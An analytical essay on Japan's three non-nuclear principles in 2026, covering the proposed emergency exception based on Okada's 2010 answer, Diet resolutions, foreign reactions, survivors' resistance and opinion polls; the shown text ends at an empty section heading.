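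Takaichi kept to the same position in Hiroshima on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles* quotes her as saying her administration "firmly maintains as a policy direction" all three principles. Asked about the security documents, she said only that a study was in progress. By September neither she nor Koizumi had publicly proposed new wording for the third principle. According to Gaens, the government still left room for a cabinet to authorise a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship in a national emergency, the position Okada set out in 2010.

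## The emergency exception: from the Okada answer to the 2026 security documents

Takaichi's government has left room for a nuclear-armed ship in an emergency, relying on one reply that Katsuya Okada gave in a parliamentary committee on 17 March 2010, when he was foreign minister in a Democratic Party of Japan government. Later cabinets have accepted that reply. In the autumn of 2026, officials began to consider writing it, or something broader, into the three security documents. As of 6 December, the cabinet had not decided whether to do so, or in what words.

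### Okada's reply in committee

The inquiry Okada had ordered into the secret Cold War understandings on nuclear-armed ships reported on 9 March 2010. It confirmed that Tokyo and Washington had interpreted "introduction" differently for decades, which raised the question of what Japan would do if the United States asked to bring a nuclear weapon in. Two days later, at a foreign ministry policy session attended by about 20 lawmakers, one of them asked Okada what would happen if an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons had to land in Japan during a conflict. According to the ministry's summary, *第２３回外務省政策会議* (2010), Okada began his reply by citing the prime minister's commitment to the three principles.

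Akira Kasai, a Communist, pursued the matter in the lower house foreign affairs committee on 17 March. The minutes, 衆議院外務委員会 (2010), show that he started with submarines, and that the deputy foreign minister told him American attack submarines had called at Japanese ports 500 times from 2000 to 2009. Los Angeles-class submarines, the type that could carry the nuclear Tomahawk, made 481 of those calls. The US Navy had kept that missile ashore since 1992 but had not yet retired it. Kasai demanded that the government clearly abide by the principles, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Foreign minister hints at N-weapons brought into ports in emergency* (2010).

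Okada would not rule out a nuclear port call. He said that if an emergency arose and Japan could not protect its safety without temporarily allowing one, the government of the day would stake its fate on a decision and explain it to the public. The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki quotes this answer from the record in his newsletter *非核三原則と原潜* (2026).

The answer contains four conditions. There must be an emergency, the visit must be a temporary port call, Japan must have no other way to protect itself, and the cabinet must decide openly and take responsibility for the decision. Okada did not define an emergency or say whether the public would be told before the ship arrived or after it left. He also did not say that a cabinet should allow the visit. Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, pointed out in November 2026 that Okada went on to say he was not calling for an exception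 to the principles in emergencies.

Even so, the answer changed the official position. Earlier governments had said that Japan would always refuse if the United States asked to bring nuclear weapons in. Okada himself had until then declined to answer, calling the question hypothetical. *歓迎すべき岡田外相の非核三原則に関する新発言* (Takamine 2010) welcomed the new position. Takamine, a researcher at the Okazaki Institute think tank, had feared that the inquiry would make the principles more rigid, constrain later governments and weaken American deterrence. He had some reason to worry about Okada, who favoured a nuclear-weapon-free zone in East Asia and had talked of moving half a step out from under the American umbrella.

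### How later governments took it over

The Democratic Party lost power in December 2012, but its successors kept the answer. On 14 February 2014 Fumio Kishida, then Shinzo Abe's foreign minister, told the lower house budget committee that the cabinet still held Okada's position. Akahata's *Foreign Minister hints at breach of Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2014), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked him for it. Kishida took the same position as prime minister in March 2022, soon after calling nuclear sharing unacceptable. The two statements were compatible because Okada had spoken only of a visiting American ship.

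Takaichi has also adopted the Okada answer. Kawasaki observes that whenever someone asks her about the three principles, she says she upholds them and follows the Okada answer. Okada, as foreign minister, wanted less reliance on American nuclear weapons, and Takaichi thinks the third principle is unrealistic, yet both have used the same sentence. It has been easy to agree on, partly because no cabinet has had to act on it. Since Okada gave the answer, American surface ships and attack submarines have carried no nuclear weapons, and Washington has never asked to bring any into Japan.

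### October to December 2026

The new documents come years ahead of schedule. *Japan's national security*, an essay collection from Brookings, an American research institute, attributes this to the worsening security environment and notes that Takaichi's "commanding presence in the Diet" helps her pursue an ambitious programme. On 5 October she told the Diet that she would revise the documents by the end of the year.

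Her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), had already asked for a "realistic review" of non-introduction in its June proposal. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays the Mainichi Shimbun's later findings on where that request came from. A JIP source told the newspaper that the prime minister's office had urged the party to "go a step further", because there were things the LDP could not bring itself to say. The Mainichi also reported that the proposal followed almost word for word the views of Kazuhisa Shimada, a former senior defence ministry official. If this is right, Takaichi's own office had arranged part of the pressure her partner put on her. However, the source was anonymous, and a junior partner has an interest in appearing close to the prime minister.

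On 14 October Shinichi Isa of Komeito questioned Takaichi in the lower house budget committee. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi had said that Washington understood Japan's position well, and that under present circumstances the government did not envisage a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons. Isa asked why, in that case, anyone needed to discuss the third principle. Takaichi replied that the government upheld the three principles as a policy, but that there was room to consider how the new documents would express them. 日本時事新聞's *公明・伊佐氏、非核三原則「持ち込ませず」の見直し論ただす* (2026) reports this exchange as Komeito described it. Akahata's *「緊急時」核持ち込み容認* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that she called the Okada answer itself open to consideration. Either version was a change from August, when she had refused to discuss the wording at all.

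Isa's question was a good one. The missile that might bring nuclear weapons back to American attack submarines is due in limited numbers in 2032. Japan replaced its 2013 strategy after nine years and is replacing the 2022 one after four, so it could well write another before then.

According to Kawasaki, the Nikkei newspaper wrote in October that the government and ruling parties were thinking of citing Okada's reply in the security documents. Kyodo reported on 5 November that the government was considering an exception to non-introduction. Five days later, Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that the government would keep the three principles and was leaning towards including the substance of Okada's remarks "in some form". The government would make its final decision after talks between the LDP and the JIP and a hearing with a panel of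 experts.

One senior official did not want Okada's name in the text. The Nagasaki broadcaster NCC's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026) reports that the official wanted the Takaichi government to use its own words, and quotes the official as wondering how long people would keep calling it the Okada answer. This may just be reluctance to credit a political opponent. But Okada's answer included conditions, and a cabinet that rewords it has to choose which of them to keep.

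In April the cabinet changed the rules on arms exports to allow sales of lethal weapons in principle. On 24 November the Asahi Shimbun reported that the government might also delete a passage in the preamble to those rules that recalls Japan's policy of observing the three non-nuclear principles. A government source told the Asahi that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited the drive to expand exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) summarises the report.

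That explanation is not very convincing for the nuclear passage, since Japan can sell frigates and missiles abroad without touching the three principles. The deletion would not affect whether American nuclear weapons may enter Japan. It would remove the principles from one cabinet document just as the government was considering an exception to them, and some in the ruling party worried that the public would think the principles were being taken lightly.

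The expert panel seems to have been cautious. On 4 December, China Central Television's *日本拟年内修订"安保三文件"* (2026) relayed a Japanese report that the panel would meet the following week to complete its recommendations. According to the report, the panel would probably favour keeping the principles and call them an important basic idea behind Japan's defensive posture, and it would also record that some people wanted to discuss non-introduction. The government aimed to finish the revision on 18 December.

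If the panel writes this, it will give the cabinet support for keeping all three principles and some political cover for an exception, without recommending one. The cabinet now looks unlikely to delete the third principle, because neither the Jiji report nor the expected text of the panel's advice suggests doing so. It could still include an exception or, as now, leave the matter to ministers' answers in the Diet. It could name Okada, repeat his conditions or drop some of them. It has not settled the arms-export preamble, and the date is only a target.

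Nuclear weapons are a small part of the revision. The government plans to make stronger denial capabilities a central aim, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) reports, and to address arms production and warfare using drones and artificial intelligence. A separate argument concerns nuclear-powered submarines for Japan's navy. The panel intended to ask for a "comprehensive decision" on them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026).

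### What changes if the exception is written down

Writing down the Okada answer might change nothing, since governments have accepted it for 16 years. A cabinet can already admit a nuclear-armed ship in an emergency, as it could under the new text. China and North Korea can read the Diet minutes, so publishing the position would probably add little deterrence.

The effect inside the Japanese government would be greater. Ministries take direction from the National Security Strategy, whereas a minister's reply in committee is mainly a guide to what later ministers should say. A sentence in the Strategy would give the defence and foreign ministries a mandate to prepare for a visit. They could choose ports, plan how to inform a governor or mayor, agree with Washington on how it would make a request, and rehearse the decision in the tabletop exercises that the two countries already hold. Supporters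 can reasonably say that a cabinet should not have to work all this out during a war, and opponents can reasonably reply that officials who have prepared a visit in detail will find it easier to recommend one.

A written exception would also be harder to abandon quietly. At present, a future prime minister who disliked the Okada answer could stop repeating it or return to the old line that Japan would always refuse. Once the exception was in the Strategy, that prime minister would have to revise the document or publicly disown part of it. The principles themselves are also harder to abandon quietly because they are in writing. The 2022 text describes observing them as a basic policy that will not change in future. If the cabinet keeps that sentence and adds an exception after it, readers will have to decide which qualifies the other.

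The most important effect of publishing the exception may be to lower the political risk of using it. Okada described a government staking its survival on the decision, which makes sense only if the decision departs from what the government has promised. A cabinet that let in a ship under a published exception could say that it was following its own strategy. Parliament could still bring it down, but the accusation of breaking a promise would carry less weight, which is presumably why some supporters want the exception published.

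The last of Okada's conditions, the duty to explain the decision to the public, is hard to reconcile with US policy. To explain why it had admitted a nuclear-armed ship, the government would have to say, or at least strongly imply, that the ship was armed, which the United States neither confirms nor denies. Washington might make an exception in a crisis, since a secret visit cannot reassure anyone, but it might also want to hide the submarine. If it insisted on silence, a Japanese cabinet could keep its promise to explain or its ally's secret, but not both. Drafters could avoid the problem by leaving out the duty to explain, but that would remove the part of Okada's answer that most protects voters.

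They also have to decide what counts as an emergency, because Okada's word has no fixed legal meaning. Japan's 2015 security laws do define a "survival-threatening situation", in which an attack on a close partner endangers Japan's own existence, and Takaichi told the Diet in November 2025 that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could amount to one. The government normally needs the Diet's approval before it orders the Self-Defense Forces into action in such a situation, though it may act first if there is no time. Tying the exception to that category would bring the Diet into the decision. None of the reports mentions such a plan, and it would have a drawback for advocates of deterrence, because a visit might be most useful before the fighting, when the legal conditions were not yet met.

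### Four wordings, three cases

The cabinet could keep the 2022 text unchanged, add a reference to Okada's answer with his conditions, write a broader exception for the entry of nuclear weapons in an emergency, or delete the third principle. The table shows how each option would apply to a routine visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, a visit by one during a crisis over Taiwan, and the storage of American nuclear bombs at an air base in Japan. It is based on the assumptions that the government keeps its own definition of introduction and that Washington asks before bringing a weapon in.

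| Wording | Peacetime port call | Port call in a Taiwan crisis | Bombs stored at an air base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 text | Barred | Barred on paper, but a cabinet could invoke the Okada answer | Barred |
| Reference to Okada | Barred | Allowed if the cabinet sees no other way to protect Japan, and explains its decision | Barred, because the answer covers only temporary port calls |
| Broader exception | Barred | Allowed if the cabinet judges that there is an emergency | Possibly allowed during an emergency |
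| Third principle deleted | For the cabinet to decide | For the cabinet to decide | For the cabinet to decide |

A reference to Okada's answer would not let a cabinet permit anything it cannot already permit. It would have only the administrative and political effects described above. If the text keeps all his conditions, critics who say that the reference would gut the principles are therefore exaggerating.

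Jiji described the plan as allowing "the entry of nuclear weapons in emergencies", which may be shorthand for Okada's port call or may be closer to the intended text. If the new Strategy mentioned only introduction or entry, the exception would be much broader than Okada's, because the Japanese government's definition of introduction includes storing weapons on land and giving a nuclear-armed ship a home port. Whether the exception covers only a submarine's short stop or also a stock of bombs could depend on whether the drafters keep Okada's words "temporary port call". That phrase does not obviously cover even a bomber that has to land, although lawmakers had asked Okada about that case the week before.

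Storage at an air base would also be hard to confine to an emergency. The United States would want guarded storage and trained crews in place before it moved nuclear bombs to Japan, and vaults take far too long to build once a crisis has begun. A government that took the broader wording seriously would therefore come under pressure to build them in peacetime. Takaichi's refusal of nuclear sharing would not prevent this, because it concerned joint management of American weapons, and she has not said in similar terms that none could ever be stored in Japan.

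Deletion would not oblige Japan to accept nuclear weapons. The United States would still have to consult Tokyo, at least about weapons on land, and the cabinet could still refuse. But the cabinet would have to justify each refusal to an ally on the merits, because it could no longer say that Japanese policy ruled the weapons out.

The table also shows that the exception does not address the best argument for revising the principle, which concerns routine peacetime visits by submarines that may carry the new cruise missile in the 2030s. Neither form of the exception would allow those visits. Both would allow a visit in a Taiwan crisis, but Yokosuka would then be within range of Chinese missiles, and the captain of a nuclear-armed submarine would have strong reasons to stay at sea. An emergency visit could still be useful as a signal or for a damaged vessel. But the government may use up much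 of its political support on an exception that leaves its most likely practical problem unsolved, and then face the same argument again when the missile enters service.

### Can a cabinet change what the Diet resolved?

In the October exchange, Isa said the principles were more than government policy and that neither a prime minister's judgement nor a cabinet decision could overturn them. Komeito has a particular attachment to the Diet's first resolution on them. It proposed the text in November 1971 with the LDP and the Democratic Socialist Party, and one of its members, Yoshiyuki Asai, read it out. The House passed it without objection, and Sato then solemnly declared that his government would observe the principles.

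Kawasaki makes the same objection in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道* (2026). He argues that the Diet has repeatedly and unanimously confirmed the principles as national policy since 1971, so one administration may not change them without a resolution or even a debate. He also objects to the timetable, because he thinks the Diet should discuss the panel's report before the cabinet decides. The current session is due to end on 12 December, the panel was to finish its work that week, and the cabinet hopes to decide on the 18th. Members would have a few days at most to debate the panel's advice, and they might never debate the final text before the cabinet adopted it.

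The government could point out that it did much the same in 2022, when the cabinet approved the current documents on 16 December, six days after the Diet session closed. But the panel had reported more than three weeks before the approval, and the cabinet left the three principles unchanged.

Ministers have mostly answered the constitutional objection by denying that they are overturning anything. Takaichi says her government upholds the principles as a policy. Yamazoe pressed Motegi in the upper house foreign affairs and defence committee on 19 November, accusing the government of using only the convenient half of Okada's answer and ignoring his remark that he was not proposing an exception. Motegi replied that this was "not necessarily" so. According to Akahata's *答弁「つまみ食い」許さない* (2026), Motegi took Okada to mean that a government could uphold the principles as policy and still have no choice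 but to accept a temporary nuclear port call.

Yamazoe appears to be right about the record. Okada described what a cabinet might do in extreme circumstances and declined to turn that into a rule, as a written exception would. Motegi's reading is still a possible account of how the principles and Okada's answer fit together, and governments have in effect relied on it since 2010.

The critics overstate their legal case, because the resolutions are not statutes. Their argument from constitutional practice is stronger. The 1976 resolution contains the phrase "under all circumstances", and Takeo Fukuda's view was that governments must defend the principles as long as the Diet's call stands. A cabinet that took both seriously would ask the Diet for a new resolution before publishing an exception.

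Takaichi could probably get a new resolution through the lower house, where her coalition has a large majority, but she has no majority in the upper house. Even in the lower house, a contested vote would lack the near-universal support that gave the old resolutions their authority. This helps explain why a cabinet decision is attractive. Akahata, the Communist Party newspaper, suggests that officials judged a change to the principles themselves too difficult and chose to weaken them by placing the Okada answer beside them. Akahata is not neutral, but the reports from Jiji and Kyodo are consistent with this.

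The critics' own record weakens their claim that the cabinet's move is unprecedented. Okada gave his answer without first asking the Diet to amend its resolutions. Komeito then sat in government from 2012 to 2025, a period in which the Abe and Kishida cabinets said they were following his answer. If a cabinet can never depart from the resolutions on its own authority, the departure began in 2010 and Komeito tolerated it for 13 years. Komeito's members can fairly say that tolerating an oral answer about a remote possibility is different from approving a written exception, but that is a difference of degree.

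Kawasaki would settle the matter by having Japan join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021 and has 75 parties. The treaty forbids its members to let anyone station or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory, so it would give part of the third principle the legal force it lacks. It does not expressly mention ships in transit or in port, the case Okada addressed. It also forbids members to encourage or assist the use of nuclear weapons, which would be very hard to reconcile with relying on American ones. The Japanese government has shown no interest in joining. Asagiri (2026), in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come*, notes that it stayed away even from the treaty's first review conference, held from 30 November to 4 December.

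### Reactions in China, Russia and North Korea

Chinese state television presented the revision as a threat. On 4 December it cited unnamed analysts who said that Japan was steadily abandoning its defensive posture and challenging the post-war order, and that other countries should act together to restrain it. The broadcaster said in the same report that the Japanese panel would probably support keeping the three principles, which suggests that Beijing's criticism will not depend much on the final wording. The defence ministry's accusation in June also came months before anyone reported a plan for an exception.

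North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, also criticised the plan in mid-November, according to China.com's *朝中社批日拟写入无核三原则例外条款* (2026). If Japan let a nuclear-armed submarine into port during a Korean war, Pyongyang could cite the visit to deny Japan the exemption that North Korea's 2022 law gives to non-nuclear states. But the American bases in Japan already give Pyongyang grounds to do so, and writing the exception into a strategy document adds little to them.

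The Russian business newspaper Kommersant wrote on 6 December that Japan's plans worried Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang as well as the Japanese public. *Беспринципная политика* ("Unprincipled policy", 2026) predicted that the new documents would move Japan away from the three principles. That goes further than the Japanese reports, which say Japan would keep all three principles and make an exception to one. The prediction is the newspaper's, not the Russian government's. An official protest from Moscow would be hard to take at face value, since Russia says it has placed its own nuclear weapons in Belarus, a far more permanent arrangement than a ship's visit to Yokosuka.

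These reactions are a poor reason for Japan to reject an exception, because all three governments would probably object to any revision that strengthened the alliance, but they are a better reason to draft it narrowly. If the text allowed only a temporary port call when Japan had no other means of protecting itself, Japanese diplomats could tell South-East Asian governments, or the other parties to the NPT, that Japan's position had not changed since 2010. They could not say that if the text allowed nuclear weapons into Japan whenever the cabinet declared an emergency.

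## Resistance rooted in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Only Japanese politics can stop an emergency exception, though foreign governments can criticise one. Takaichi has called the third principle unrealistic, and her cabinet could drop it by its own decision. Even so, her government seems likely to keep all three principles and qualify one. Much of its caution comes from the memory of the bombings of August 1945. Survivors, the two bombed cities, local assemblies and several parties have made it politically damaging for a prime minister to abandon the principles openly. They have had less success against cabinets that change what the principles allow while saying they are keeping them.

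### How memory became a constraint

The atomic bombs killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). The survivors, or hibakusha, had little public voice at first. American occupation censors restricted newspaper coverage of the bombs, and many survivors hid their exposure for fear that employers or prospective in-laws would reject them. The hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954 gave them a national audience. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against such weapons, and in August 1956 survivors meeting in Nagasaki founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation of their organisations. It demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and state help for the people the bombs had injured. The Diet passed a law on survivors' medical care the following year.

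Politicians find it hard to dismiss survivors' testimony as partisan, although the wider movement against nuclear weapons was often partisan. That movement split in the 1960s, partly over whether to condemn Soviet tests, and Hiroshima still has two survivors' federations with the same name. Despite the split, survivors' groups in the city meet the prime minister every August and present a list of requests.

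Prime ministers now normally speak at the annual ceremonies in Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, so they have to describe their nuclear policy twice in four days, in front of survivors and television cameras. Hiroshima's mayor has read a peace declaration almost every 6 August since 1947. In 1971, the year of the Diet's first resolution on the principles, Sato became the first serving prime minister to attend the Hiroshima ceremony.

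Hiroshima's leaders use the annual memorial ceremony to challenge the government's nuclear policy. GetHiroshima's *81 Years On* (2026), a local English-language account, describes about 50,000 people at the 2026 ceremony. Mayor Kazumi Matsui blamed political leaders for the failure of that year's NPT review conference and urged Japan to join the nuclear ban treaty without delay. The prefecture's new governor, Mika Yokota, went further, calling for a complete break with nuclear deterrence in front of a prime minister whose defence policy depends on it.

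Outside the two cities, local assemblies can send written opinions to the Diet and the government, which have no duty to act on them. A survey by the Communist Party's newspaper found that 282 local governments had adopted resolutions supporting the principles by 29 January 2026, according to Japan Press Weekly's *282 municipalities call for Japan's adherence to 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). Kyodo counted only 82, according to a Global Times report from August, but its count covered opinions sent since Takaichi took office, while the party newspaper may have included older resolutions. Japan has about 1,800 local authorities, so both figures represent a small minority. But conservatives hold many of the seats in most assemblies, and a resolution that passes has usually won some of their votes.

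A cabinet can ignore this resistance unless it affects people whose support the prime minister needs. For most of the period since 1999, the most important of these people were in Komeito, whose backing the LDP needed in the Diet and at elections. Komeito grew out of Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist lay organisation that has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Kishida and others in the LDP also defended the principles. Voters had the least influence, mostly through what these politicians expected them to do.

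### One verb in two speeches

The official Japanese text shows that Takaichi used the phrase *kenji shite ori* ("is upholding") when she spoke about the three non-nuclear principles in Hiroshima on 6 August 2026. Her predecessors had usually used wording closer to "uphold and" or "while upholding", according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

Ishiba (2025), in *Address by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru at the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Ceremony*, promised that Japan would lead efforts towards a world without nuclear weapons "while continuing to firmly uphold" the principles. Takaichi's wording differed slightly, stating a present fact about the principles and then describing Japan's mission to work for abolition. If a cabinet revised the third principle in December, it would break Ishiba's promise without making Takaichi's statement false.

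Junya Ogawa of the Centrist Reform Alliance immediately objected that Takaichi had "merely described the current situation" and should have made a commitment for the future, according to Jiji Press' *Opposition Leaders Voice Concerns over Takaichi's Hiroshima Address* (2026). Tomoko Tamura, the Communist leader, made the same complaint. Yuichiro Tamaki of the Democratic Party for the People thought Takaichi had only repeated long-standing policy, but he wanted Japan to keep the principles and ruled out nuclear sharing. Sohei Kamiya, who leads the right-wing party Sanseito, found nothing unusual in the speech.

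Anyone reading only the English versions could easily miss the change. GetHiroshima thought Takaichi had kept close to her predecessors' language. The official Japanese text shows that she used the same verb form in Nagasaki, three days after her Hiroshima speech. But the government's translation, *Address by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the Nagasaki Peace Memorial Ceremony*, is stronger than what she said, stating that Japan "remains firmly committed" to the principles.

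The constraint seems to have weakened since August 2015, when Shinzo Abe left the principles out of his Hiroshima speech. Survivors protested, and he restored them in Nagasaki three days later. Takaichi faced similar criticism over a smaller change but repeated her wording. She kept the principles in, but accepted several days of bad publicity to avoid promising anything about the future.

She was no more forthcoming in private with survivors on the day of the Hiroshima speech. They asked whether she planned to change the principles, and she answered that the government was firmly maintaining them. Their written requests said that a revision "goes against our wishes and therefore cannot be tolerated", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Refrains from Denying Revision of Nonnuclear Principles* (2026). In Nagasaki, when a reporter asked about the security documents, she declined to discuss their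 wording but said that the government "continues to uphold" the principles "as a fundamental policy", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press Regarding Her Attendance*. Her August wording left room for the emergency exception that officials were considering by November.

### What the polls measure

In each of these polls from December 2025 to the summer of 2026, more people supported the restrictions than opposed them.

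| Pollster | When | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji Press | December 2025 | Not stated | Should Japan review the principles, particularly the third? | 46.6% keep the current policy, 28.2% review it |
| Jiji Press | 9–12 January 2026 | 2,000 approached, 58.5% answered | Do you agree with the official who said Japan should possess nuclear weapons? | 62.6% no, 16.7% yes, 20.7% unsure |
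| University of Tokyo | 9–12 February 2026 | 2,146, online | Should Japan develop its own nuclear weapons? Should the US deploy its weapons in Japan? | More than half reluctant or opposed in both cases |
| Japan Association for Public Opinion Research | June–July 2026 | 3,000 approached | Should Japan uphold the principles? Should it pursue nuclear sharing? | 76% uphold them, 77% against sharing |
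| NHK | Probably 7–9 August 2026 | 1,205, by telephone | Should Japan defend the principles? | 59% yes, 33% no, 8% no clear answer |

The questions are paraphrased. Both Jiji results come from Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026), and the University of Tokyo's come from Goroku, Iida and colleagues' *UTokyo ROLES Survey* (2026). An association of Kyodo and its member newspapers ran the June–July poll. Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026) relays Kyodo's report of that poll, and Li's *Poll shows 76% in Japan support upholding Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026) adds the result on sharing from the newspaper Ryukyu Shimpo. The NHK figures come from Sputnik's Chinese service, which dates the fieldwork to July. August is more likely, because Sputnik published the story on 11 August and the days it gives fell on a weekend in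 August but in midweek in July.

Support for the restrictions was lowest in the poll that drew attention to the third principle. The pollsters used different methods and questions, so the difference between 46.6 and 76 per cent should not be read as a rise over seven months. A more likely explanation is that people asked about all three principles together endorse the ban on American weapons along with the more popular bans on a Japanese bomb. About a quarter of respondents in Jiji's December poll chose neither answer, and they may be the easiest for a government to persuade.

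Question wording also explains most of the apparent contradiction between the 2022 and 2026 results. In March 2022, majorities in the Mainichi and Sankei polls wanted Japan to discuss nuclear sharing, yet four years later 77 per cent rejected sharing. The 2022 pollsters asked mainly about holding a discussion, and in the Sankei poll most people who wanted a discussion chose an answer that also ruled out adopting sharing.

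None of the questions in the table describes the emergency exception the cabinet is considering, so the 76 per cent figure does not show what respondents think of it. Some of the 76 per cent would regard the exception as a breach of the principles, while others might accept the government's claim that it leaves the principles in place.

### Principle or preference

Headline poll figures cannot show how many of the people who want Japan to uphold the principles reject nuclear weapons on principle, and how many only have a strong preference against them. People who reject them on principle would give the same answer whatever China did or the United States asked for, while the others might change their minds if the danger grew.

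Prime Minister Takaichi is known for her hawkish views on defence, but in polling 57.6 per cent of her cabinet's supporters disagreed with the official who wanted a Japanese bomb. That official was her adviser and had justified the proposal by the threat from three neighbours. The disagreement among her supporters makes opposition to a national arsenal look fairly firm.

Opposition to American weapons may depend more on circumstances. Goroku and colleagues asked people to pick up to three imminent threats to Japan's security. Being dragged into other countries' wars came second, at 37.8 per cent, just ahead of an attack by another country, at 34.7 per cent. About half of respondents saw the United States as a threat. Some of the opposition to American weapons therefore probably reflects distrust of American wars, which could grow or fade with Washington's behaviour. In the June–July poll,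 90 per cent at least somewhat disapproved of American military action against Iran and Venezuela.

People who dislike nuclear weapons can still want to be protected by them. In the University of Tokyo survey, more respondents thought that the American nuclear umbrella protected Japan than thought it did not, and most expected the United States to intervene if China, Russia or North Korea attacked. Many Japanese people seem to accept nuclear deterrence as long as the weapons stay outside Japan. That attitude helps protect the third principle in peacetime, when nuclear-armed submarines can stay at sea. It would protect the principle less in a crisis if a prime minister said that the umbrella now depended on letting one into port.

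Survey experiments can separate the two groups better than ordinary polls. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the United States had asked to bring a nuclear-armed submarine into Yokosuka during a blockade of Taiwan, tell the other half nothing, and compare the answers. Even that would only measure reactions to an imagined crisis. Washington has not asked Tokyo for permission since Okada gave his answer, so reactions to a real request remain untested.

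Real events are a rougher test of public support. Since February 2022, the Japanese public has seen Russia threaten to use nuclear weapons and Chinese missiles land in Japan's exclusive economic zone, yet a large majority still supported the principles in the summer of 2026. A gradual rise in danger has therefore not been enough to overturn them. This is weaker evidence about a sudden emergency, which is the case the exception is meant for.

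### The survivors' argument about exceptions

Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor in Nagasaki, objected to the plan in an interview with NCC on 12 November 2026. "If you create an exception, the exception comes to have power," he said. He thought the main task of diplomacy was to prevent any emergency in which someone would want to bring in a nuclear weapon. He said people always ask what Japan would do if someone attacked, but that it would be far safer if Japan worked to lead the world away from that situation. He also warned that when two countries build up their forces out of mutual suspicion, neither knows when to stop.

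Japan's rules on arms exports support his point about exceptions. Takenaka describes how Takeo Miki's government decided in 1976 to refrain in principle from exporting arms. In 1983 Yasuhiro Nakasone's government made an exception for defence technology going to the United States. Abe's cabinet replaced the rules in 2014 with ones that allowed exports for five purposes, such as rescue and minesweeping, and Takaichi's government removed most of the remaining limits in April 2026. Each step made the next seem less drastic. But the process took 43 years from the first exception, even though manufacturers were pressing for sales throughout. The Okada answer, which is effectively an exception, has existed for 16 years and no cabinet has used it. An exception can evidently go unused for a long time if nobody has a steady interest in widening it. The new American cruise missile could create such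 an interest in the 2030s.

Supporters of deterrence reply that remembering the bombings does not protect Japan. Chinese and North Korean commanders have no reason to spare Japan because it was bombed in 1945, and at that time Japan had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that had them. If the lesson of Hiroshima is that no Japanese city must suffer another nuclear attack, they can argue that Japan should do whatever makes an attack least likely. Takaichi has made a milder argument from the bombings. She told the survivors that Japan understood the inhumanity of nuclear weapons better than any other nation, and gave this as a reason to pursue disarmament through what her government calls realistic and practical steps.

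The survivors' best answer is in Yokota's speech. According to the prefecture's text, she argued that deterrence has a basic contradiction because it cannot work unless a state is prepared to use the weapons. Anyone who relies on the American nuclear umbrella accepts that a president might order the nuclear bombing of another city, as an earlier president did with hers. Supporters of deterrence would say that this readiness is what keeps the weapons from being used. No state has used one in war since 1945, but deterrence, luck and the revulsion that survivors have helped to spread could each help explain that.

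The reply is right that memory alone would not stop an attack, but Yamakawa was recommending diplomacy and did not claim that it would. His argument is weak on what Japan should do if diplomacy fails, which he prefers not to plan for. The government, though, makes a weak case that a visit by a nuclear-armed ship would help at that point, since a nuclear-armed submarine could deter an attack from the open sea. Someone who fully accepts deterrence could therefore still share Yamakawa's doubts about this exception.

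### Absence from the ban treaty

Survivors have fought hardest for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Japan has refused to join since its adoption in 2017. On 24 November 2026 Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced that Japan would not attend the treaty's first review conference, even as an observer, Asagiri reports. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who was to preside, had said that Japanese attendance would be especially important. The treaty also requires its members to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, a subject on which Japan has more experience than any other state.

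The government's reasons have changed little. Kishida told the Chugoku Shimbun that the treaty mattered but that no nuclear-armed state had joined it, so Japan should concentrate on involving those states (Higuchi, 2022, *Prime Minister Kishida, in Chugoku Shimbun interview, stresses adherence*). Takaichi told reporters in Nagasaki that the treaty was important and could lead towards a world without nuclear weapons, but that Japan had to consider what would be "truly effective" for its own security and for disarmament. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations objected to this approach in 2025, arguing that disarmament on terms acceptable to the nuclear powers was almost impossible while they relied so heavily on their arsenals.

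Japan's refusal to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is consistent with the rest of its policy, because joining would mean giving up the American nuclear umbrella or radically reinterpreting it. Its refusal to attend the treaty's meetings as an observer is harder to defend. Observers accept no obligations, and Germany's alliance survived when it sent observers in 2022 and 2023 while hosting American nuclear bombs, although it too stayed away in 2025. Japan probably stays away more to avoid any sign of doubt about deterrence while it seeks more reassurance from Washington.

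The survivors can make it painful for a government to withdraw from an existing policy, but they have not been able to make one adopt a new policy, such as joining the treaty. Even Kishida turned them down, and Komeito could not get Japan so much as observer status during its years in the coalition. A cabinet can weaken their resistance by keeping the third principle but adding an exception, because it can then deny that it is withdrawing from anything.

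### Fewer survivors and fewer allies in the Diet

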